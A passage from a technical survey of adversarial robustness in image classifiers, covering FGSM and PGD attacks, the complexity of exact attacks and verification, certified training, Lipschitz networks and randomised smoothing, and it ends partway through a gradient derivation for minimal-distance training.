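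Shaham and colleagues proposed training neural networks on the worst-case loss. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) also proposed this in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*. They started from the smallest-perturbation problem of Szegedy and colleagues and solved a linear approximation of it, as each step of DeepFool does, but they used the network's output probabilities instead of the class scores. For training, they switched to the worst-case loss within a fixed radius.

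Huang and colleagues also turned the smallest-perturbation method into a fixed-radius attack by scaling the perturbation up to the full radius. On an MNIST network, this attack lowered accuracy slightly more than following the gradient of the loss. However, it needs ten gradients, one for each class, instead of a single gradient, so they trained with the loss gradient.

Shaham and colleagues call the exact inner maximum intractable in general, and Huang and colleagues call it difficult. Both teams therefore maximised a linear approximation of the loss, which can be done exactly.

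### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already used this shortcut for the ℓ∞ norm. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, computed at x. For a small perturbation,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

Only the sum g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … depends on δ. The ℓ∞ limit restricts each δᵢ to the interval from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, which requires δᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε if it is negative. The solution for the whole sum is

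δ = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the approximate loss by ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs one gradient per input. Shaham and colleagues derive the corresponding steps for other norms. Under ℓ2, the perturbation points along g itself. Under ℓ1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, it spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest gradient. Some MNIST digits needed only this change to a single pixel before the network misclassified them.

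For logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact perturbation that maximises the loss within the radius. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens, and the attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Random noise within the same limits is much less effective, because its positive and negative contributions to g·δ tend to cancel.

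FGSM becomes unreliable when the gradient at x poorly predicts the loss elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues cite an experiment by Shaham and colleagues in which a trained network kept 70% accuracy against FGSM at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every digit into the same uniformly grey image. The network assigns that image a single label, so its robust accuracy at this radius can't be much above 10%.

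### Projected gradient descent

PGD repeats the signed step and computes a new gradient each time. It is called descent because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative. For the ℓ∞ ball, the procedure is:

1. Choose a starting point x₀ at random in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient gₜ of the loss at the current point xₜ.
3. Move to xₜ + α · sign(gₜ), where α is the step size.
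4. Clip each coordinate to within ε of its original value and, for images, to the legal pixel range. The result is xₜ₊₁.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and 7 steps of 2. In both cases, the steps are too few and too small for every pixel to cross the whole ball. For example, an MNIST pixel that starts 0.3 below its original value can rise by at most 0.4, so it ends at most 0.1 above that value.

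A small network with two inputs shows how PGD can succeed where FGSM fails. It has one rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The score is

3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 + 12 · max(0.25 − x₂, 0)

and the network returns the positive class when the score is above zero. The input (1, 0.5) is positive, with score 2 and logistic loss 0.127. Let ε be 0.5. At this input, lowering either coordinate lowers the score, so FGSM chooses δ = (−0.5, −0.5). The linear approximation predicts a score of 2 − 7 × 0.5 = −1.5, which would be an error. But once x₂ drops below 0.25, the last term grows faster than 4x₂ shrinks, and the actual score at (0.5, 0) is 1.5.

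The table follows PGD from the starting perturbation (−0.2, 0.2) with α = 0.2.

| Step | δ before clipping | δ after clipping | Perturbed input | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (−0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.7) | 2.2 | 0.105 |
| 1 | (−0.4, 0) | (−0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| 2 | (−0.6, −0.2) | (−0.5, −0.2) | (0.5, 0.3) | −0.3 | 0.854 |
| 3 | (−0.7, −0.4) | (−0.5, −0.4) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.403 |

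In the second step, clipping returns the first coordinate from −0.6 to −0.5, and the network now makes an error. The third step overshoots to (0.5, 0.1), where the network is right again. The gradient for x₂ has the opposite sign there, so the fourth step returns to (0.5, 0.3), and PGD alternates between these two points. An implementation should therefore keep the highest-loss point it has visited, not just the last. Even that point has a lower loss than the true maximum of 0.974 at (0.5, 0.25), which steps of 0.2 from this start never reach.

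On real networks the extra steps make a large difference. Mądry and colleagues tested an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% accuracy on unperturbed images. Accuracy fell to 32.7% under FGSM, 4.1% under 7-step PGD and 3.5% under 20-step PGD.

### The restart experiment

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result of PGD depends on its starting point. For five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around the image, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. They did this for normally trained networks and for networks trained against PGD.

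For each image and network, the runs found many separate maxima with similar losses and no extreme outliers. The maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. In a ball of radius 0.3 around a 784-pixel digit, the expected distance between two random points is about 6.9 in the ℓ2 norm, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

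Mądry and colleagues concluded that the inner problem is tractable, at least for first-order methods, which use only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. They conjectured that no first-order attack will find significantly higher maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD also withstands every other first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to resist attackers with limited computing power.

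They acknowledged that much higher, isolated maxima might still exist. PGD reaches a maximum only if it starts in that maximum's basin of attraction, the region from which its steps lead there. If a basin fills one millionth of the ball, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 random starts all miss it. In high dimensions, a basin can be wide and still fill almost none of the volume. A box half as wide as the ball in each of 784 directions takes up 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of its volume, or about 10⁻²³⁶. The experiment therefore shows what PGD typically finds but can't show how high the loss goes elsewhere.

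Attacks that reach similar loss values can still produce different classifications, because an image near the decision boundary may need only a slightly higher loss to be misclassified. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 93.2% accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack from one start and 89.3% against a 100-step attack with 20 restarts.

### Later tests of the conjecture

How much the loss varies between starting points depends on the network. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran PGD from 10,000 starting points on a network trained with a penalty on its logits. For some images, only a few starts reached a loss high enough to guarantee an error. An MNIST network trained with another such method, logit squeezing, had 70.6% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD from one start. Its accuracy fell to 39.0% with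 200 larger steps, and to 5.0% when 10,000 restarts were added. A PGD-trained network had 95.2%, 92.7% and 88.0% accuracy against the same three attacks. The 40-step attack overestimated this network's accuracy by much less, but it still missed errors on about 7% of the images.

*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) tests the conjecture more directly because its attack is also a first-order method. The attack combines each new gradient with earlier search directions, and succeeded more often than APGD. PGD-based searches tend to keep moving towards the same local maximum, while the new attack covered more of the ball. One run of 500 steps did almost as well as five randomly started runs of 100 steps, so the variety came more from the search directions than from the starting points. PGD is therefore not the strongest first-order attack, although the conjecture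 rules out only significantly better ones.

An exact solver can measure how many errors PGD misses, because it either finds an adversarial example within the radius or proves that none exists. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used such a solver on several small MNIST networks and got an answer for every test image. The last column of the table gives the share of errors that PGD missed, counting only images that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation.

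| Network trained with | ℓ∞ radius ε | Error without perturbation | Robust error found by PGD | Exact robust error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A provable bound on the loss | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| A provable bound on the loss | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| A provable bound on the loss | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| A provable bound on the loss | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
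| PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |

The misses were concentrated among images whose minimal distance was only slightly below ε. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to the basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which PGD reaches an error. When the nearest error is close to the edge of the ball, the ball usually contains few errors and few starting points that lead to them. They warn that a network could appear robust to PGD simply because many of its minimal distances are just below ε.

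Other searches that don't rely only on gradients of the loss have also found errors that PGD missed. The attack in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) uses semidefinite programming to replace the original problem with an easier convex one. On small ReLU networks, it found adversarial examples for 30% of the tested images on which PGD had failed.

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searches over patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. For a fixed pattern, the network is a linear function of its input, and linear programming finds the worst perturbation exactly. The number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, so the attack bounds the score over groups of patterns, discards groups that can't contain an error and examines the most promising ones. It also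 guides the search with perturbations from faster attacks that almost caused an error. It found errors on inputs that, according to Zhang's conference slides, had withstood AutoAttack and 1,000-step PGD with 500 restarts. The conjecture covers only first-order attacks, so these results don't refute it, but they show that withstanding such attacks doesn't prove robustness.

### Cost and unfinished searches

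The amount of computation PGD needs is known in advance. Each step needs one gradient, so an attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts computes 2,000 gradients per input, compared with one for FGSM. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) recommends increasing both steps and restarts when computing power isn't limited. When it is limited, using more steps per run means using fewer restarts.

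Many inputs don't need all the allotted steps. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports a median of three steps to fool an undefended image classifier at ε = 4/255, yet three widely used software libraries ran every step without checking for success. Robust networks take more computation to test because many attacks fail and run through all their steps. A fixed step size can make PGD revisit the same points, as in the example above, and a failed run can stop early if such a cycle is detected.

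PGD projects each step onto the perturbation set, so the search can stop after any step and return a permitted input. If the network misclassifies that input, the original counts towards the robust error at ε, even if a worse perturbation exists. Even if it doesn't, the loss there is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and its gradient with respect to θ can be used for training. A minimum-norm attack stopped equally early may have found no error, or only one much further from the original input than the nearest.

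## How hard the two problems are to solve exactly, and what can be proved

Finding the smallest perturbation and finding the worst one within a fixed radius are about equally hard when both require exact answers. Szegedy and colleagues called the exact minimal distance "a hard problem", while Mądry and colleagues concluded that the inner problem of training is tractable. But Mądry and colleagues were referring to the loss values that gradient attacks reach, not the true maximum, so the two remarks don't show that finding the smallest perturbation is harder.

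### Converting one answer into the other

Suppose a solver can always determine whether any perturbation of size at most ε makes the classifier err on x. Repeated queries then find d by bisection. If d lies between 0 and 1, the first query uses ε = 0.5. The answer shows whether d is at most 0.5, and the next query tests the middle of the remaining interval. Each query halves the interval, so k queries locate d to within 2⁻ᵏ, and ten queries locate it to within 0.001.

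The small ReLU network used above to illustrate PGD has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 + 12 · max(0.25 − x₂, 0). The nearest error to the input (1, 0.5) is at (2/3, 0.25), so the ℓ∞ distance d is 1/3. Queries for an error within 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125 of the input return yes, no, yes and no, so d is between 0.3125 and 0.375. For stored images, whose pixels take whole-number values from 0 to 255, eight queries find the ℓ∞ distance of a correctly classified image exactly.

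*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes bisection as the typical way to obtain the minimal distance d from a fixed-radius solver. Converting the other way only requires comparing d with the radius ε.

Computing the worst-case loss takes one more step, because d determines whether some perturbation within ε causes an error but not how high the loss gets. An exact solver for smallest perturbations can also find the smallest perturbation that raises the loss to a chosen level t. Bisection over t then gives the worst-case loss at ε.

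With an attack in place of an exact solver, bisection gives only an upper bound on d.

### Finding an adversarial example

In complexity theory, the class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains those for which every yes answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One problem in NP is 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their negations joined by "or". 3SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists. To show that another problem is at least as hard as 3SAT, one translates every 3SAT formula into an instance of that problem.

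Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for neural networks in *Reluplex*. Their problem asks whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions and produces an output that meets others. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, restate the proof and repair gaps in it. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y or z" becomes

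1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z)

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The clause values add up to the number of clauses only if every clause holds. Fractional inputs could spoil this, so the network also computes max(0, c − x) + max(0, x + c − 1) for each variable, with a small constant c. On the interval from 0 to 1, this sum equals c only at the two endpoints.

Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is in NP by using the input as the short proof, but they did not show that the input's description is short enough. Sälzer and Lange use a list of the active ReLUs as the proof. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input, if one exists, in polynomial time. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, so is the number of lists to try, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Without such a bound, it is NP-hard even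 for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Deciding whether an adversarial example exists within radius ε is a special case of this problem, and *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that it is still NP-complete. The proof translates a logical formula into a network. Every coordinate of the original input is 1/2, and so is the ℓ∞ radius, so the attacker can reach any point with coordinates between 0 and 1. A coordinate above 1/2 means true, and any other value means false. The network returns class 0 at the original input. Everywhere else, it evaluates the formula and returns class 1 if the formula holds.

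For the formula "(a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c)", the point (1, 0, 0) is an adversarial example, because both clauses hold when only a is true. If a formula has no solution, its network has no adversarial example. The problem is in NP because running the network is enough to check a proposed example. The proof assumes that inputs have a fixed number of bits, as image files do.

This theorem covers both definitions. Marro and Lombardi define an attack as a search for the smallest perturbation and call it successful if that perturbation fits within ε. An exact solver for the minimal distance would therefore decide 3SAT, and so would one for the largest logit margin within ε. An estimate of the largest margin with an error below 1 would also be enough, because the margin in their network is 1 where the formula holds and −1 elsewhere. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with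 Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that finding the worst-case loss over a box of perturbations is NP-hard for some ReLU networks.

Weng and colleagues asked whether approximating the minimal distance is easier than computing it exactly. They started from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element. For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the answer is two. In the simplest version of their network, each set has an input that is 1 if the set is chosen and 0 if not. Each element has a hidden unit that is 1 if a chosen set contains that element, and the output is positive only if all these units are 1. The ℓ1 size of a perturbation from the all-zero input is the number of chosen sets, so the minimal distance is the size of the smallest cover.

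The minimal ℓ1 distance is hard to approximate because set cover is. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bound within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of this distance for every ReLU network with n neurons, where o(1) vanishes as n grows. For scale, ln n is about 9.2 when n is 10,000, but the theorem concerns growth with n and does not apply to any single size.

This result applies to fixed radii as well as distances. Its proof shows that it is hard to tell networks with an error within r from networks with no error within αr, where α is the approximation factor. An exact fixed-radius solver could tell them apart with a single query at r, so answering that query must be hard too.

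### Finding robust parameters

A defender needs parameters for which every permitted perturbation fails, whereas an attacker needs only one perturbation that works. The defender's problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains questions of the form "is there an A such that every B passes a given polynomial-time test?" Here A is a choice of parameters and B is a perturbation. Even checking one choice of parameters means proving that no adversarial example exists. Researchers conjecture that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP. If so, its hardest problems would have no efficient algorithm even if every NP problem could be solved in a single step.

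Marro and Lombardi proved that finding robust parameters for a ReLU network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for one input. They turn some of a formula's variables into parameters and the rest into inputs. The network returns class 0 at the original input and class 1 wherever the formula holds, so parameters are robust if no choice of the input variables makes the formula true. With the formula "a and b", where a is a parameter and b an input, setting a to false is robust, but setting it to true is not, because the formula is then true whenever b is.

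The theorem depends on restricting the parameters, which must be 0 or 1 in the proof. Without a restriction, the task is often trivial, because a network whose last-layer weights are all zero gives the same answer everywhere, and the definition requires only a constant answer within the radius, not an accurate one. The printed theorem mistakenly states the condition as "if the parameters are allowed, they are robust", which any forbidden choice would satisfy. The proof correctly requires parameters that are both allowed and robust.

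The result applies equally to both definitions, because "no perturbation of size at most ε causes an error" and "d is greater than ε" hold for the same parameters.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. They draw an analogy with logic, where formulas of the form "there is an A such that for every B" are much harder in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems. But their theorems concern the worst case, and they prove them using networks built to encode formulas. Networks trained on photographs may be much easier to attack or verify, and an average-case theorem would need assumptions about the data. Some defences also failed for simpler reasons. Defensive distillation, for example, hid the gradient but hardly moved the decision boundary.

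A defence that works at test time can reverse the asymmetry between attacker and defender. In Marro and Lombardi's *Counter-Attack*, the defender runs an exact attack on every incoming input and flags the input if any point within ε of it gets a different answer. If an attacker changes the answer by moving x to a point x′ within ε, then x is a point within ε of x′ with a different answer, so the defender flags x′. Running this defence is NP-hard, and fooling it with a perturbation larger than ε is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

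Worst-case hardness is therefore no reason to prefer one definition of robustness over the other. Solving either problem exactly on arbitrary networks can fairly be called intractable, but approximate attacks for both problems run routinely on large networks.

### Bounds from both sides

When the exact answer is too hard to compute, an attack and a certificate can bound it from both sides. An attack gives an upper bound on d or a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A certificate holds for all permitted perturbations, so it gives a lower bound on d or an upper bound on the loss. The table shows both kinds of bound for the small ReLU network at (1, 0.5), using the ℓ∞ norm.

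| Method | Lowest score within ε = 0.5 | Worst-case loss at ε = 0.5 | Minimal distance d |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, best of three steps | at most −0.3 | at least 0.854 | at most 0.5 |
| Exact solution | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.333 |
| Linear bounds on the ReLU | at least −0.75 | at most 1.14 | at least 0.291 |
| Interval arithmetic | at least −1.5 | at most 1.70 | at least 0.286 |
| Lipschitz constant | at least −3.5 | at most 3.53 | at least 0.182 |

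Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact solution. This network is linear on each side of x₂ = 0.25, so two linear programs are enough. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases. The Reluplex algorithm splits a ReLU into cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues used it to verify properties of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. According to Weng and colleagues, verifying a network of this size on a single input can still take a few hours.

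Mixed-integer programming leaves the choice of cases to a general-purpose solver. Let a be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and suppose that a lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. The solver receives a variable z that must be 0 or 1, a helper variable s, and the constraints

y − s = a, 0 ≤ y ≤ M⁺(1 − z), 0 ≤ s ≤ M⁻z

If z = 0, then s is 0 and y equals a, so the ReLU is active. If z = 1, then y is 0 and the ReLU is inactive. All other constraints are linear for the ℓ∞ norm. The same encoding works for both definitions, because the solver can either minimise the size of the perturbation or maximise the logit margin over perturbations of size at most ε.

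Complete verifiers can settle every case given enough time. Current ones use branch and bound, the kind of search over ReLU patterns that Zhang and colleagues turned into an attack. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case, while incomplete verifiers only compute bounds in polynomial time and sometimes return no answer.

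### How close attacks come to the exact distance

Exact solvers also let researchers measure how much attacks overestimate d. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks (including PGD, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and uniform noise) on about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation found for each image. They then computed the exact distances with the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues. For each dataset they used three small architectures, each trained in three ways, two of which involved PGD.

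The attacks overestimated the mean distance by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10 with settings chosen for strength, and by 4.65% and 2.04% with faster settings. Under the strong settings, the error was below 1/255, the smallest step between stored pixel values, for about 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. A straight-line fit predicting the exact distance from the attack's distance explained over 99% of the variance on average, so a simple correction would remove most of the overestimate.

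These results are encouraging for attacks, but the networks had only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the normally trained ones reached at most 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Marro and Lombardi also excluded examples for which the solver didn't prove an optimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, and attacks may do worse on these. Even small overestimates matter when many true distances lie just below ε. The strong attacks and the solver together took about 45,000 processor-core hours, while the fast attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer.

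### Certificates from Lipschitz constants

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. In the small network, the score can change by up to 11 times the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation. The score at (1, 0.5) is 2, so reaching zero takes a perturbation of at least 2/11, or about 0.182. This bound is loose because the slope of 11 occurs only where x₂ is below 0.25, and the shortest path to an error stays outside that region.

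Szegedy and colleagues proposed bounding a network's L by multiplying the constants of its layers. For a layer that applies a weight matrix and then a ReLU, the largest singular value of the matrix can serve as this constant under the ℓ2 norm. Leaving out the normalisation layers, their bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate for several classes. Under the ℓ2 norm, the answer can't change within a distance of

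(highest logit − second-highest logit) / (√2 · L)

With a gap of 10 between AlexNet's top two logits, this certifies an ℓ2 distance of about 0.000009, whereas the perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found had a length of about 2.5. The product of the constants is an accurate estimate only if every layer in turn amplifies the same perturbation as much as it can, which may not be possible. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a small product would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

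A more useful approach is to build the network so that the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants stays small. If every layer has a constant of 1, the whole network has a constant of at most 1, and training can then be used mainly to widen the gap between the logits. Many such networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths and therefore keep the bound tight. The certificate needs only one forward pass and gives a distance for each input without a radius chosen in advance. The predicted class cannot change within that distance, but it may still be wrong.

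Lipschitz networks used to be small, with at most about 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. These larger networks improved certified accuracy over earlier ones by up to 8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1, and accuracy kept rising with size.

### Training on an upper bound of the worst-case loss

Other certificates start from a fixed ε and bound the network's output. Interval arithmetic is the simplest method. In the small network with ε = 0.5, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between 0 and 1, so the ReLU's input lies between −0.75 and 0.25 and its output between 0 and 0.25. Adding the lowest value of each term gives a lower bound on the score of 1.5 + 0 − 3 + 0 = −1.5. The true minimum is −0.5, and the bound falls below it because it combines x₂ = 0 with a ReLU output of 0, although the output at x₂ = 0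 is 0.25.

Linear bounds keep some of this dependence. For a ReLU whose input a ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, Weng and colleagues use two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · a ≤ max(a, 0) ≤ u/(u − l) · (a − l)

The slope here is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 1/4. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line shows that the score is at least 3x₁ + x₂ − 2.25, which is never below −0.75 within the radius. On small networks, Weng and colleagues certified distances two to three times smaller than the exact ones, but their algorithms ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

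Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss that an attack finds. If the bound for an input is below log 2 (about 0.693), the classifier is provably correct everywhere within the radius. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) obtains its bound by relaxing the mixed-integer problem to a linear program and working with the dual.

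The interval bounds worked best for training, even though they are loose. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to their smoothness, because tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous. Networks trained only on interval bounds are easy to verify but lose a lot of accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

More recent methods mix the two sides. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

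(1 − α) · (loss found by PGD) + α · (interval bound on the loss)

For the small network, α = 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.854 + 0.1 × 1.70 = 0.94. The exact value is 0.974, so the mixture is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. This does not weaken the final certificates, because a complete verifier checks the network after training.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) replaces the PGD term with one that trains the network to reproduce, on perturbed inputs, the probabilities an adversarially trained teacher gives for the original inputs. De Palma instead trains the network to match the teacher's internal features. For the ℓ2 norm, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents BRONet-L, a Lipschitz network with orthogonal layers. SortNet is an older Lipschitz network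 for the ℓ∞ norm.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof covers the whole radius.

| Dataset | Radius | Network | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | Melis and colleagues | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
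| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | ℓ∞, 1/255 | De Palma | 28.62% | 14.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | BRONet-L | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | BRONet-L | 81.6% | 42.5% |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255 has radius 108/255 divided by √3,072, or about 1.9/255. Near that ℓ∞ radius, the network trained for ℓ∞ has certificates for 65% of images, while BRONet-L has them for 42.5%.

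For the CIFAR-10 network of Melis and colleagues at 8/255, AutoAttack leaves 36.69% accuracy, so the true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. The gap between the two bounds is much wider for networks trained only against attacks. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, but the verifier certified only 1.2% on the first 500 test images, with up to 600 seconds for each. At 8/255, the figures were 41.62% and 0.0%. The low certified figures don't show that these teachers are fragile, since the verifier may have run out of time. At 8/255, the certified student was easier to verify than its teacher but less accurate on unperturbed images (55.13% versus 78.16%).

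### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a distance without analysing the network's layers. It turns any base classifier into a new one that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the base classifier gives the winning class on a noisy copy of x. Shifting x by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and two clouds whose centres are close overlap heavily, so p can't fall very far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that after a shift of ℓ2 length ‖δ‖, the probability is still at least

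Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The class remains the winner while this is above one half, so the certified distance is σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, it is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes this as the strongest known ℓ2 radius and ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading approaches for that norm.

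The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may still make errors very close to x. The certificate is also probabilistic, because p must be estimated from samples. If the base classifier assigns the same class to all of 10,000 noisy copies, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.9993. The certified distance is then about 3.2σ, which is the most any input can get without more samples. Increasing σ raises this limit but makes the noisy images harder to classify.

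One remedy is to clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also trains the classifier on the denoiser's mistakes. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. Certification on ImageNet takes a lot of computation. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy samples per image to compute the certified radius and tests only 250 of the 50,000 validation images.

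## How each definition yields a gradient for training

Worst-case hardness doesn't favour either definition, but training also needs a usable gradient with respect to the parameters θ. Both the worst-case loss and the minimal distance involve a search over δ, and the perturbation found changes with θ. Under suitable conditions, which are stricter for the minimal distance, an ordinary gradient at one perturbed input is enough, so training doesn't have to differentiate through the steps of the attack.

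### Differentiating the worst-case loss

Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one input, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in the perturbation set S. The contents of S don't depend on θ, and a theorem that Danskin published in 1966 covers maxima of this kind. It requires S to be closed and bounded, and L to have a gradient with respect to θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ. If θ moves in a direction h, φ then changes at the rate

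φ′(θ; h) = max h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ that attain the maximum loss

If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, this simplifies to

∇φ(θ) = ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

A training step can therefore find δ*, hold it fixed, and treat x + δ* as an ordinary training input. The gradient doesn't need to account for how δ* shifts as the weights change, because δ* maximizes the loss over S. If δ* lies inside S, the loss is flat there, so a small shift in δ* has no first-order effect. If δ* lies on the surface of an ℓ2 ball, the loss can rise only in the outward direction, but δ* can move only along the surface, so a small shift again has no first-order effect.

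The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = 0 confirms this. At ℓ2 radius 0.5, the worst perturbation moves the input (1, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.1), where the score is 2.5. The logistic loss there falls by 0.076 per unit of score, so the theorem gives −0.076 × (0.7, 0.1) as the gradient with respect to w. Differentiating the exact formula for the worst-case loss, log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₂ − w·x)), gives the same result, even though this formula accounts for how δ* changes direction with w.

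### Differentiating the minimal distance

Let m(θ, δ) be the logit margin at x + δ. The minimal distance d(θ) is the smallest ‖δ‖ that satisfies m(θ, δ) ≥ 0. Here θ appears in the constraint, so a change in θ changes which perturbations count as successful. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, point out that Danskin's theorem doesn't apply for this reason, and derive the gradient from the constraint itself. Suppose that the classifier is right on x, that the nearest error δ* is unique, and that m and the norm are smooth around it. The derivation takes three steps:

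1. The nearest error stays on the decision boundary as θ changes, so m(θ, δ*(θ)) = 0 throughout. Differentiating gives ∂m/∂θ + ∇δm · dδ*/dθ = 0.
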